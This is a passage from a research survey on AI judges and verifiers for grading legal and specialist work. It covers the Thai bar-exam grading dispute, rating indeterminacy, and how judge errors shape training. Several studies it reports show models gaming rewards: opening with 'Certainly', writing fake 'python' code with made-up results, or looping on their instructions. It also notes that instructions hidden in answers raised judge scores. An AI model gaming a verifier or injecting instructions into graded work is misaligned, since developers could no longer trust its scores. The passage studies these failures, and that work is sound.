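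Rubrics also fail in ways that can be hard to notice. In a Polish study, an AI judge given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a public procurement law exam scored three model-written judgments 85 to 90 out of 100. The examination committee had scored them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. A rubric that awards points for many small elements can give a high total to an answer that gets the main issue wrong, unless it specifies which errors are fatal. All-pass grading avoids this if the rubric includes the main issue. Rubric judges can also be manipulated. In one study that Nagl cites, hiding instructions in the answer raised the score in 56.9% of attempts across the graders.

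Few legal benchmarks have validated their judges thoroughly enough to detect such failures. Nagl lists 19 evaluations of automatic legal graders, and seven report no figure for how reliable the human grades were. One compared its judge only with other AI judges, and another validated its judge on three exam scripts that had all passed.

Nagl finds that studies often make the same uneven comparison as Legal Research Bench, even when both figures exist. The difference can be large. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, while the reliability of the average of all 17 was 0.96.

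The two methods suit different decisions, so a developer may need both. Pairwise comparison is quick and works well for deciding which of two systems lawyers would rather use, provided that the evaluator controls for length. A rubric works well for deciding whether to send a memo to a client, because the reviewer needs to know what is missing. Yang and colleagues suggest giving lawyers the rubric as a guide while they compare two answers, which might preserve some of the reasons for their choices without reducing every quality to points.

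A larger test of pairwise judging is under way. In *LegalBench2*, Guha describes a benchmark in which several expert attorneys rank answers through pairwise choices, on tasks from contract drafting to legal aid. It is meant to identify which AI judges reliably prefer the answers that attorneys prefer. The LegalBench V2 project page has a call for pairs that lawyers wrote themselves. Such pairs would avoid the use of prompting to create better and worse answers, although the stronger human drafts may also be longer. Guha expects experts to disagree reasonably about some pairs and proposes a separate leaderboard for each attorney.

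## A bar-examination panel that split

A separate leaderboard for each attorney is useful only if attorneys differ consistently. If they differ because of random slips, averaging their verdicts works better. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a disagreement that looks consistent. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 exam essays. On three essays, two examiners gave 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2.

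The essays came from a mock exam in early 2026, in which 42 people preparing for the bar and eight language models each answered three questions on partnership and company law. All three examiners graded the essays of five participants. One of the five was Claude Opus 4.6, but the examiners didn't know that any models had taken part. Every grader, human or AI, had the question, the Bar Council's grading regulation, a reference answer and the essay. None saw another grader's score.

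### The missing section number

All three contested essays answer the same question. A company replaces its directors and registers the change. Before the official gazette publishes it, two of the former directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The company has to pay the seller. Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code would normally let the company rely on the registered change, but Section 1023/1 removes that defense against a seller who acted in good faith. According to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, the essays reach the right conclusion without naming Section 1023/1.

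When the final answer is correct, the regulation awards points for the quality of the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Points |
|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 |
| Good | 7–8 |
| Very good | 9–10 |

The rubric doesn't specify how to score an answer that omits the decisive section. Examiner A treated this omission in the first essay as fatal, while Examiner B considered the good-faith rule implicit in the argument. The table shows their scores alongside those of four AI judges.

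| Essay | A | B | C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The examiners agreed much more on the other 12 essays. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for all 15 essays and 0.73 without the contested three. The paper goes too far in calling agreement "universal" where the regulation is complete, because on one of those essays A gave 0 and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5.

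The paper treats both readings of the regulation as legitimate, but A's score for the first essay is hard to defend. The question has two parts worth five points each, and Section 1023/1 matters only to the first. The regulation requires graders to score each issue separately. The candidate got both conclusions right, and in the published comment A criticizes only the reasoning about the missing section. Even if the essay earned no points for the first part, it could have earned up to five for the second. A may have had other objections or misapplied the regulation.

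The three low scores may not reflect one consistent reading either. On the second essay, A objected that the candidate reached the right conclusion "by a wrong route", which is a different complaint from a missing section number.

### Where the AI judges landed

On the contested essays, 25 of the 26 judges gave average scores closer to those of B and C than to A's. The paper counts 22 as siding with the majority, but some of these averaged as low as 5.2, and only 16 had averages between 6 and 8. The three larger models in the table mostly chose "acceptable", which falls between A's verdict and that of B and C.

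No judge gave all three essays a low score. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A, scoring two of them strictly, but its correlation with A across all 15 essays was only 0.22, so it didn't grade by A's standards in general.

Doing better on the exam didn't make judges favor the strict reading. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 out of 30 when it took the exam and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but as judges they gave the contested essays similar averages of 6.0 and 6.5. Some judges also reached the majority's scores for poor reasons. GPT-5.4 Mini seems to have graded only the conclusions, since it gave these essays 7.5 to 8 points, the range for good reasoning, even though it described their reasoning as wrong or incomplete.

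All of this rests on three essays that answer one question. Adding more AI judges shows how different models handle that question, but it doesn't add more disputes. Three examiners are also too few to show which reading is more common. If one of the three is strict, the 95% confidence interval for the share of strict examiners among all Thai examiners runs from about 1% to 91%, so the panel's majority reading could be the less common one.

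### How selection builds in the majority reading

Developers often choose the judge that agrees best with an expert panel. Suppose they measure agreement by the average distance between a judge's scores and the panel's median. With three examiners, the median is the middle score, so it acts much like a majority vote. The medians for the contested essays are 7, 7 and 6.

Now imagine a judge that gives A's scores on those three essays and exactly the median on the other 12. Its average distance over all 15 is

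$$\frac{6 + 6 + 4}{15} = 1.07$$

The same figure, calculated from the published scores, is 0.73 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.80 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three would beat the strict judge, even though they were off by an average of 0.75 to 0.88 points on the 12 essays where the strict judge made no errors. The developer would reject the strict judge solely because of the three contested essays, without asking whether its reading was defensible.

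Selecting the judge that best fits the panel's mean would favor one that gives each contested essay about 5 points, since the means are 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. No examiner gave any of these essays a score between 2 and 6, so the selected judge would be giving compromise scores that none of the experts had chosen.

### What the judges' agreement shows

The three larger judges had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. Alpha measures reliability, so the higher figure doesn't show that the judges grade more accurately. Without the three contested essays, the figures are 0.79 and 0.73, so nearly the whole gap comes from those essays, on which the judges gave similar scores and the examiners didn't.

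The judges as a whole didn't agree that closely either, with an alpha of only 0.56 among the 22 that the paper groups with the majority. The examiners' figure is also very uncertain because of the sample, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.71.

Another question asks who owes the money when a supplier sells chicken to one partner in a business over the other partners' objections. Examiners B and C considered one candidate's final answer incorrect, but the AI judges Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all accepted it.

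The first refrigerator essay raises a similar doubt. In the published English translation, the candidate cites only Section 66, on a company's purpose. Yet A and the same three judges said the candidate relied on Section 1023. They may have meant that the argument followed that section's substance. If they meant an actual citation and the translation is complete, all four agreed on a citation that isn't in the essay.

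Shared materials account for some of the judges' agreement. Alpha fell to 0.57 when the researchers withheld the regulation and to 0.47 when they withheld the reference answer. It makes sense to share a good reference answer, but if it contains a mistake, judges that rely on it may well agree on the mistake.

### Combining verdicts from experts who disagree

A majority vote cancels out many independent mistakes, as it did for the attorneys who graded legal research. But when experts interpret a rule differently, the vote makes the minority's interpretation an error, so the result depends on who was on the panel. If two of the three Thai examiners had been strict, the same AI judges would have looked far too generous.

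Adjudication can catch simple oversights, such as a paragraph that one examiner missed, and can produce a written rule for later cases. Akarajaradwong and colleagues didn't let the examiners align their standards before grading, in order to measure their natural disagreement. A short conversation might have ended the dispute over Section 1023/1, but discussion doesn't always help. The two annotators of the customer-service runs met to clarify what counted as following the policy, and their agreement didn't improve. Adjudicated labels also hide which items were disputed, as they did for the health answers.

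Evaluators can instead keep the distribution of verdicts. For the first refrigerator essay, they would record that one examiner gave a low score and two gave high ones. They could then run a judge several times, or ask it for probabilities, and compare its distribution with the panel's. This takes little extra work when several experts have already graded each item, as physicians did for health answers and lawyers did for legal work scored with rubrics.

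A distribution helps identify contested items, but it is a poor guide to individual grades. A judge that gave the essay a low score in a random third of its runs would match the panel well, yet the candidate's grade would depend on luck. With only three examiners, the distribution is also a rough estimate.

### Letting raters mark every acceptable verdict

Even a precise distribution doesn't show why experts chose different verdicts. Two experts may each reject the other's verdict, or both may consider either verdict reasonable and happen to choose differently. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater may consider more than one rating of an item correct. Most rating forms don't capture this because they require a single choice. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking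 raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable, which gives each rater a "response set".

For a pass-or-fail task, the share of raters who choose "pass" on a forced-choice form is

$$P(\text{choose pass}) = P(\text{accept only pass}) + f \times P(\text{accept both})$$

where $f$ is the chance that a rater who accepts both verdicts picks "pass". Two very different panels can produce the same result:

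| | Opposing views | Everyone accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "pass" | 2/3 | 0 |
| Accept only "fail" | 1/3 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0 | all |
| Value of $f$ | not needed | 2/3 |
| Choose "pass" when forced | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Would accept "fail" | 1/3 | all |

Two thirds of the raters in the first panel think a judge is wrong to answer "fail", while none in the second panel do. Both panels made the same forced choices, so collecting more of them would never distinguish the panels. The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices can't recover the response sets unless the form has an option for every possible combination of verdicts, such as "either verdict is reasonable".

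This matters for choosing a judge because people and models may resolve the same doubt differently. Suppose three experts review ten pieces of work. Six are clear, with only one acceptable verdict. The other four are open, meaning all three experts would accept either verdict, but at least two choose "pass" on each when they have to pick. Judge X gets two of the clear items wrong and passes all four open ones. Judge Y gets every clear item right, passes one open item and fails the other three.

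| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clear items correct | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Open items matching the majority | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Score by majority vote** | **8 of 10** | **7 of 10** |
| Open items with an acceptable verdict | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Score by response sets** | **8 of 10** | **10 of 10** |

Majority vote selects X, which made two real mistakes, over Y, which made none. Y loses only because, when either verdict is acceptable, it tends to choose "fail" while the experts tend to choose "pass".

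Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

An experiment in the first version shows how missing information can change which judge looks best. It used online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option, so nobody could tell how many of the raters who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several assumptions about that share and measured how often each judge agreed with the raters on which comments to filter out. The models they tested are now old. If none of those raters would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 61% of the comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 55% and Mistral Small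 on 84%.

Response sets need not cost more to collect. In simulations from the first version, one response-set rating per item identified good judges about as well as three forced-choice ratings. That could be a large saving, though real experts may need longer to consider every option.

When raters really disagree, evaluators using the method must still decide what share of them has to accept a verdict before it counts as acceptable. If A would accept only a low score for the first refrigerator essay, and B and C only a high one, a threshold of one third allows both scores, while a threshold of one half allows only the high one, as a majority vote would. Nobody asked the Thai examiners which other scores they would have accepted, so their split could be a firm conflict or a much milder disagreement.

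### The German rule on defensible answers

German examination law has had to deal with the same problem, because exams control entry to professions and the constitution protects the freedom to choose an occupation. According to Nagl's survey of legal grading, *SoK*, an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons. Courts check fully whether an examiner has broken this rule, but they give examiners much more freedom in judging how persuasive or well structured an answer is.

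The rule protects the candidate's conclusion, but a defensible solution with weak arguments may still earn fewer points than a stronger one. The same mistake also must not be penalized twice, so examiners have to judge the steps that follow from an early mistake on the basis of the candidate's earlier decision.

This kind of latitude is difficult to build into a rubric. In an example from Nagl, one issue is worth four points and a second is worth six, but a candidate who defensibly decides the first issue one way never reaches the second. Marking that answer out of ten limits it to four points, while marking it out of four could give full marks for much less work. Nagl's solution is for the examiner to write a separate path for each foreseeable alternative, decide how to total the points, and personally review any answer that follows an unforeseen path.

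AI judges that compare an answer with a single reference answer are likely to struggle here. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's scores for solutions to German legal cases with those of three reviewers who graded independently. The judge's scores correlated 0.76 with the reviewers' average, but according to Nagl's survey, some of the largest disagreements were over results that candidates had reached by a different route from the reference solution. The survey found no study that had deliberately tested an automatic grader on defensible alternatives.

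The German rule wouldn't settle the Thai dispute, because all three examiners accepted the candidates' conclusions and disagreed only about how much the reasoning was worth. German law leaves that mostly to individual examiners, as long as they apply the same standards to every script, so their marks can differ widely. *BenGER* cites a study in which 23 graders marked 15 beginner-level law exams on an 18-point scale. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of the marks were within one point of that exam's average.

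### When an institution has to fix one reading

Whether a candidate passes shouldn't depend on which examiner reads the essay. On the Thai exam, the gap between A and B was four to six points on one question, and the usual pass mark for all three questions is 15 out of 30. The mock exam avoided this problem by having B grade all 50 answers to the refrigerator question, so every candidate faced the same standard. Large exams can't rely on one examiner, so their organizers train graders on the same scripts, insert hidden scripts with known scores to detect drift, and resolve large differences between graders' scores.

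Benchmarks also need consistency, which response sets alone don't provide. Judge Y could pass all four open items when one agent submits them and fail all four when another agent submits identical work. The judge would get a perfect score both times, because every verdict is acceptable, but the agents' pass rates would differ by 40 percentage points. On these items, a judge's preference for one model's style could go unnoticed. A benchmark that compares agents therefore needs one rule for the open items, even if another rule would have been just as reasonable.

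An institution can openly settle on one interpretation by writing it into the grading rule. The Thai Bar Council could decide, for example, that omitting the decisive section limits that part of the answer to half marks. Examiners and AI judges could then apply the rule, and candidates would know what to expect. If graders discover the gap in the rule only after they have started, Nagl recommends recording the change and regrading every earlier script on the affected criteria.

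The Bar Council has the authority to set standards for its own exam, but a benchmark's developers can't settle an open legal question for the profession. If they accept only one of two defensible conclusions, they will fail sound legal work. They can avoid this by accepting either conclusion and setting rules for how the judge credits the reasoning behind it.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest finding the items on which a rubric gives no guidance before choosing a judge, and then reporting which of the experts' readings the judge follows. A developer could then reject a judge whose reading differs from the one the benchmark requires, without mistaking that difference for a lack of legal skill.

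## How a judge's errors pass into training

A judge's wrong verdicts distort evaluation scores. They can also change how an agent behaves if developers use them to train it. How much the behavior changes depends partly on how often the judge is wrong, but more on whether its mistakes follow a pattern the agent can learn.

### Two routes from verdicts to behavior

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe the standard ways to train on judgments of pairs. They rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which every output has a hidden score $r$. The probability that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

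$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.39 gives 80%. Developers can fit a reward model, a second model whose scores predict the recorded choices, and then train the agent to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behavior. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and uses the agent's own probabilities as scores:

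$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the agent writes output $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is its value before training, and $\beta$ controls how far training can move the agent from those starting probabilities. A further term is the same for both outputs and cancels. To predict that A beats B, the agent has to raise the probability of writing A relative to that of writing B.

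Pass-or-fail verdicts enter through reinforcement learning. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

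If two of eight attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

### Random errors in pair labels

Suppose that a fraction $e$ of the pair labels are wrong, regardless of what the outputs contain. A true preference $p$ then appears in the data as

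$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $e = 0.2$, a preference of 0.80 becomes 0.68. The better output still wins more often, so training pushes in the right direction, but less strongly. In Bradley–Terry scores, the gap between the two outputs shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The gap shrinks more for strong preferences. A preference of 0.99 becomes 0.79, which reduces the gap from 4.60 to 1.35. Random errors therefore make it harder to distinguish a dangerous answer from a slightly worse one.

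More data can compensate for wrong labels. For a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate $e$, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in performance is at most proportional to $1/((1-2e)\sqrt{n})$, where $n$ is the number of pairs. Keeping the same guarantee takes 2.8 times as many pairs at $e = 0.2$ as with clean labels, and 25 times as many at $e = 0.4$. The guarantee applies to a simplified model, so these multiples are only a rough guide. The choice of reward model also matters. The 2024 paper *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* tested error rates from 5% to 38% and found that Bradley–Terry models did best with under 10% wrong labels, while ordinary classifiers held up better as errors increased.

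The flip formula doesn't describe a rater who favors longer answers. If the rater adds a bonus $b$ for each unit of length $\ell$, their choices depend on $(r_A + b\,\ell_A) - (r_B + b\,\ell_B)$. The scores that best predict those choices are $r + b\,\ell$, so training rewards length as well as quality. Collecting more pairs makes the estimate of $b$ more precise but doesn't reduce $b$. This bonus can be large. In JudgmentBench, about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for "excellent" answers was associated with length.

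Errors that follow a pattern are hard to filter out. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated raters whose mistakes depended on features of the behavior they judged, as the mistakes of non-experts or AI models might. On simulated control tasks, existing denoising methods had trouble detecting these mistakes. An attacker can also introduce patterned errors deliberately. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, describe how carefully chosen label flips can steer DPO toward a model the attacker chooses.

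### Random errors in pass-or-fail rewards

A verifier passes correct attempts at its true positive rate (one minus its false negative rate) and wrong attempts at its false positive rate. The average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong attempt is therefore

$$J = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

A perfect verifier has $J = 1$ and a coin flip has $J = 0$. If both error rates equal $e$, $J$ is $1 - 2e$, the same factor as for pairs.

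Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested what happens as $J$ falls. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 programming problems and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at set rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on its first attempt.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
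| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model learned more slowly as $J$ fell, and when $J$ was below zero it got worse at what it could already do. Their theory predicts that any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same performance as clean rewards. The experiment ended after two passes through the problems, so it confirms that learning slows but not that performance eventually catches up.

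The two settings with $J = 0.3$ differ because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model gets a share $s$ of its attempts right, the verifier passes a share $q = \text{FPR} + J s$, where FPR is the false positive rate. The expected gap in advantage between correct and wrong attempts is

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

At $s = 0.128$, the gap is 2.99 with clean rewards, 0.68 with only false positives and 1.56 with only false negatives. False positives should therefore cut this model's initial learning speed to about 23% of normal, and false negatives to about 52%. The actual gain was about 23% of the clean-reward gain with false positives and 40% with false negatives. For a model that already gets most attempts right, false negatives should slow learning more. At $s = 0.9$, the gap is 0.68 with only false negatives and 1.76 with only false positives.

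Published error rates give $J$ for several judges and checks of specialist work. The values are rough, because the samples behind them are small.

| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on legal research criteria | 17% | 10% | 0.73 |
| State check on customer-service runs | 16% | 20% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy, same runs | 0% | 74% | 0.26 |
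| GPT-4.1 mini without the policy, same runs | 92% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Success messages in security test scripts | 55% | 40% | 0.05 |

GPT-4.1 mini agreed with the human annotators on 58% of the customer-service runs, but its verdicts would be almost useless as a reward. It passed 96% of all runs. If its verdicts were independent, every run would pass in about 72% of groups of eight, and those groups would give the agent nothing to learn from.

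### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the optimistic case in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and sometimes inverted every test result for the model's whole group of attempts at a problem. With clean rewards, the model's average score on 90 other problems was 0.890. The score stayed within one point of this when they inverted up to 20% of the groups, and fell by about two points at 30%. The intervals are wide, and the one at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

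Inverting a whole group is fairly mild noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average update is still $1-2p$ times the noise-free update. Flipping the results of individual attempts scrambles the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 with group inversions and 0.864 with flips of individual attempts, though the second figure comes from only two runs.

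Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong rewards. In October, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9 to 72.0, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem. A real judge often repeats the same mistake, and they don't claim that their result covers such persistent biases. When they replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted each test's result, a judge with 30 billion parameters led to a best score of 0.871 and one with 4 billion led to 0.704, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct results, so a high false negative rate doesn't explain the difference. The scores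 the smaller judge gave kept rising while the model's true performance fell. The model may have been learning to produce whatever the judge scored highly, but one run per judge isn't enough to establish that.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich compared random and systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They count an error as random if its chance of occurring depends only on whether the answer is correct. The chance of a systematic error also depends on the question or the output, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

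The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so they could add specific errors to the verifier and still measure the models' true performance. Each model trained for 500 steps, making four attempts at each of 64 questions per step, and then answered 500 new questions.

| What the verifier did wrong | Qwen correct | OLMo correct |
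|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| **Random errors** | | |
| Accepted 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| **Systematic false negatives** | | |
| Rejected outputs with a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejected outputs without that marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
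| **Systematic false positives** | | |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. A model that got no reward for one format switched to another and then improved as usual. When a verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen began to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But OLMo reached only 80.0% when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers, so a developer with a fixed training budget would have ended up with a worse model.

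Systematic false positives did much more damage. Performance stopped improving early when the verifier accepted near misses or "Certainly", and it collapsed when the verifier accepted "python". The researchers saw the same patterns when they repeated the main runs with three random seeds and when they trained a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

The initial error rate didn't predict which of these would happen. In one comparison, one verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the true value, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, especially with OLMo, probably because it rewarded consistent over- or underestimates. Error rates measured before training also went out of date quickly. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps.

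### What makes a pattern dangerous

Rewarding a word also rewarded the behavior that usually came with it. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly. Once nearly every output passed, the advantages were zero and learning stopped. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling code and made up its result. In one example, the correct answer was 79.637 and the model gave about −33.

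Egashira and colleagues measure this link with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

$S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*$ is the advantage they would have under a perfect verifier. $C(t)$ is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. The researchers ran 51 further experiments, each with a verifier that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these experiments show the main patterns.

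| Phrase | Outputs containing it before training | $C(t)$ | Final true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase in mostly correct work |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase in mostly correct work |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated its instructions and never answered |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Dropped the phrase and solved the problems |

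A pattern is most dangerous when the model already produces it often and it tends to accompany wrong answers. The same verifier can therefore harm one model and not another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well as with a perfect verifier. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained models against AI judges and found that the models first exploited the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produced the pattern and how often the judge accepted it.

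Models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes more easily when the mistakes are consistent. When the "python" verifier accepted such outputs only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they learned almost normally. The customer-service judge was very reliable, repeating its verdict on 98.2% of runs, but in training that consistency would also make its systematic errors easier to exploit.

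With a perfect verifier on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the verifier on every second step, and in most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. An expert panel in the verifier's place would have to give 12,800 verdicts to check every tenth step and 64,000 to check every second step. By comparison, OpenAI used 60,896 physician verdicts in its entire check of its HealthBench judge.

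### Errors in real tests and judges

Planted triggers may exaggerate the risk. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) examines false positives that already existed in a widely used set of coding tests. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks. Five runs used the original tests for rewards, about three per task, and five otherwise identical runs used about 105 additional tests per task.

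The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward. On 292 new tasks, scored with the additional tests, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points. The loss from training on the weak tests was probably no more than 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set. But that limit was generous, because training improved performance on the new tasks by only about two points. A loss of 0.75 points would still be more than a third of that gain.

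The models don't seem to have learned to exploit the weak tests. False positives made up around 15% of the rewarded attempts throughout, and their share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other models, although moderate growth can't be ruled out for one of them. About half of the false positives were actually wrong programs, and many of the others were due to faults in the additional tests. Zhang found that untrained models already made the same mistakes, and that the 55 wrong programs for the most affected task were all different. Much of the difference from the ETH Zurich results is probably because saying "Certainly" worked on every question there, while forgetting an edge case in one task doesn't help a model pass the next. But the models were small and the tasks short, and a stronger agent on a longer task might find a trick that works more widely.

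Developers can look for these weak spots before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted which tasks would later reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half the false positives.

AI judges may be more likely than tests to have a weakness that a model can exploit on every task. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge accepted generic opening phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. They also cite a weak judge whose error rate rose as a medical model trained against it.

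In one comparison in the review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. On a balanced test set, 81% accuracy means $J = 0.62$. If the errors are random, a judge at that level should only slow learning, so systematic errors are a likely cause of the decline.

The review also attributes an apparent conflict between studies to the kind of error in each. Plesner and colleagues found that imperfect rewards were good enough when the errors were random. Another group found that noisy data was destructive, but its wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

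### What each reference standard is likely to teach

| Reference standard | Error in the labels | Likely effect on the agent (inferred) | Closest result (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd taste | Misses faults that only experts notice | Produces appealing work with hidden faults | Denoising methods struggle with feature-dependent errors in simulated control tasks |
| Expert majority reading | Marks a defensible minority reading as wrong | Adopts one reading and shows too little doubt | Reward models predict clear winners even where annotators disagree |
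| Low-coverage tests | Accept work that fails in untested cases | Keeps its bugs, or exploits a trick that works across tasks | Higher training reward, with little or no loss on new coding tasks for a small model |
| Overly strict tests | Reject good work in an unexpected form | Learns more slowly and adopts the accepted form | Repairing a mathematics checker's false negatives raised a final score from 51.8 to 54.5 |

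The crowd's ratings in SummEval would be close to useless as a signal of expert quality, but a model trained on them could still learn the unidentified qualities that the crowdworkers agreed on. The likely effect of training is clearer in emotional support, where lay raters missed 40% of the replies that both clinical raters judged to endorse the user's version of events. If lay raters also find such replies more comforting, training on their choices would make endorsement more common.

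When experts are truly split, a majority vote overstates support for the more common view. If two thirds of all experts prefer one reading, a single expert's label favors it 67% of the time, the majority of three independent experts 74%, and the majority of 17 about 92%. A fixed panel, like the three Thai examiners, could favor the same reading on every item that raises the question. Keeping each expert's label isn't enough to solve this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted large score differences on disputed pairs even when training used every annotator's label separately.

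False negatives aren't always mild either. If no attempt can pass, the model gets no signal from the task. If only a hidden function name can satisfy the tests, as with the pylint task in SWE-bench Verified, training rewards remembering or guessing that name. All-pass grading can also remove most of the signal from long legal tasks. If a judge has an independent 7% chance of wrongly failing each met criterion, a perfect answer to a 60-criterion task would pass only 1.3% of the time, and about 90% of groups of eight perfect answers would contain no pass. Partial credit may therefore be a better training reward, even if all-pass grading better measures whether the finished work is usable.

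### The missing comparison

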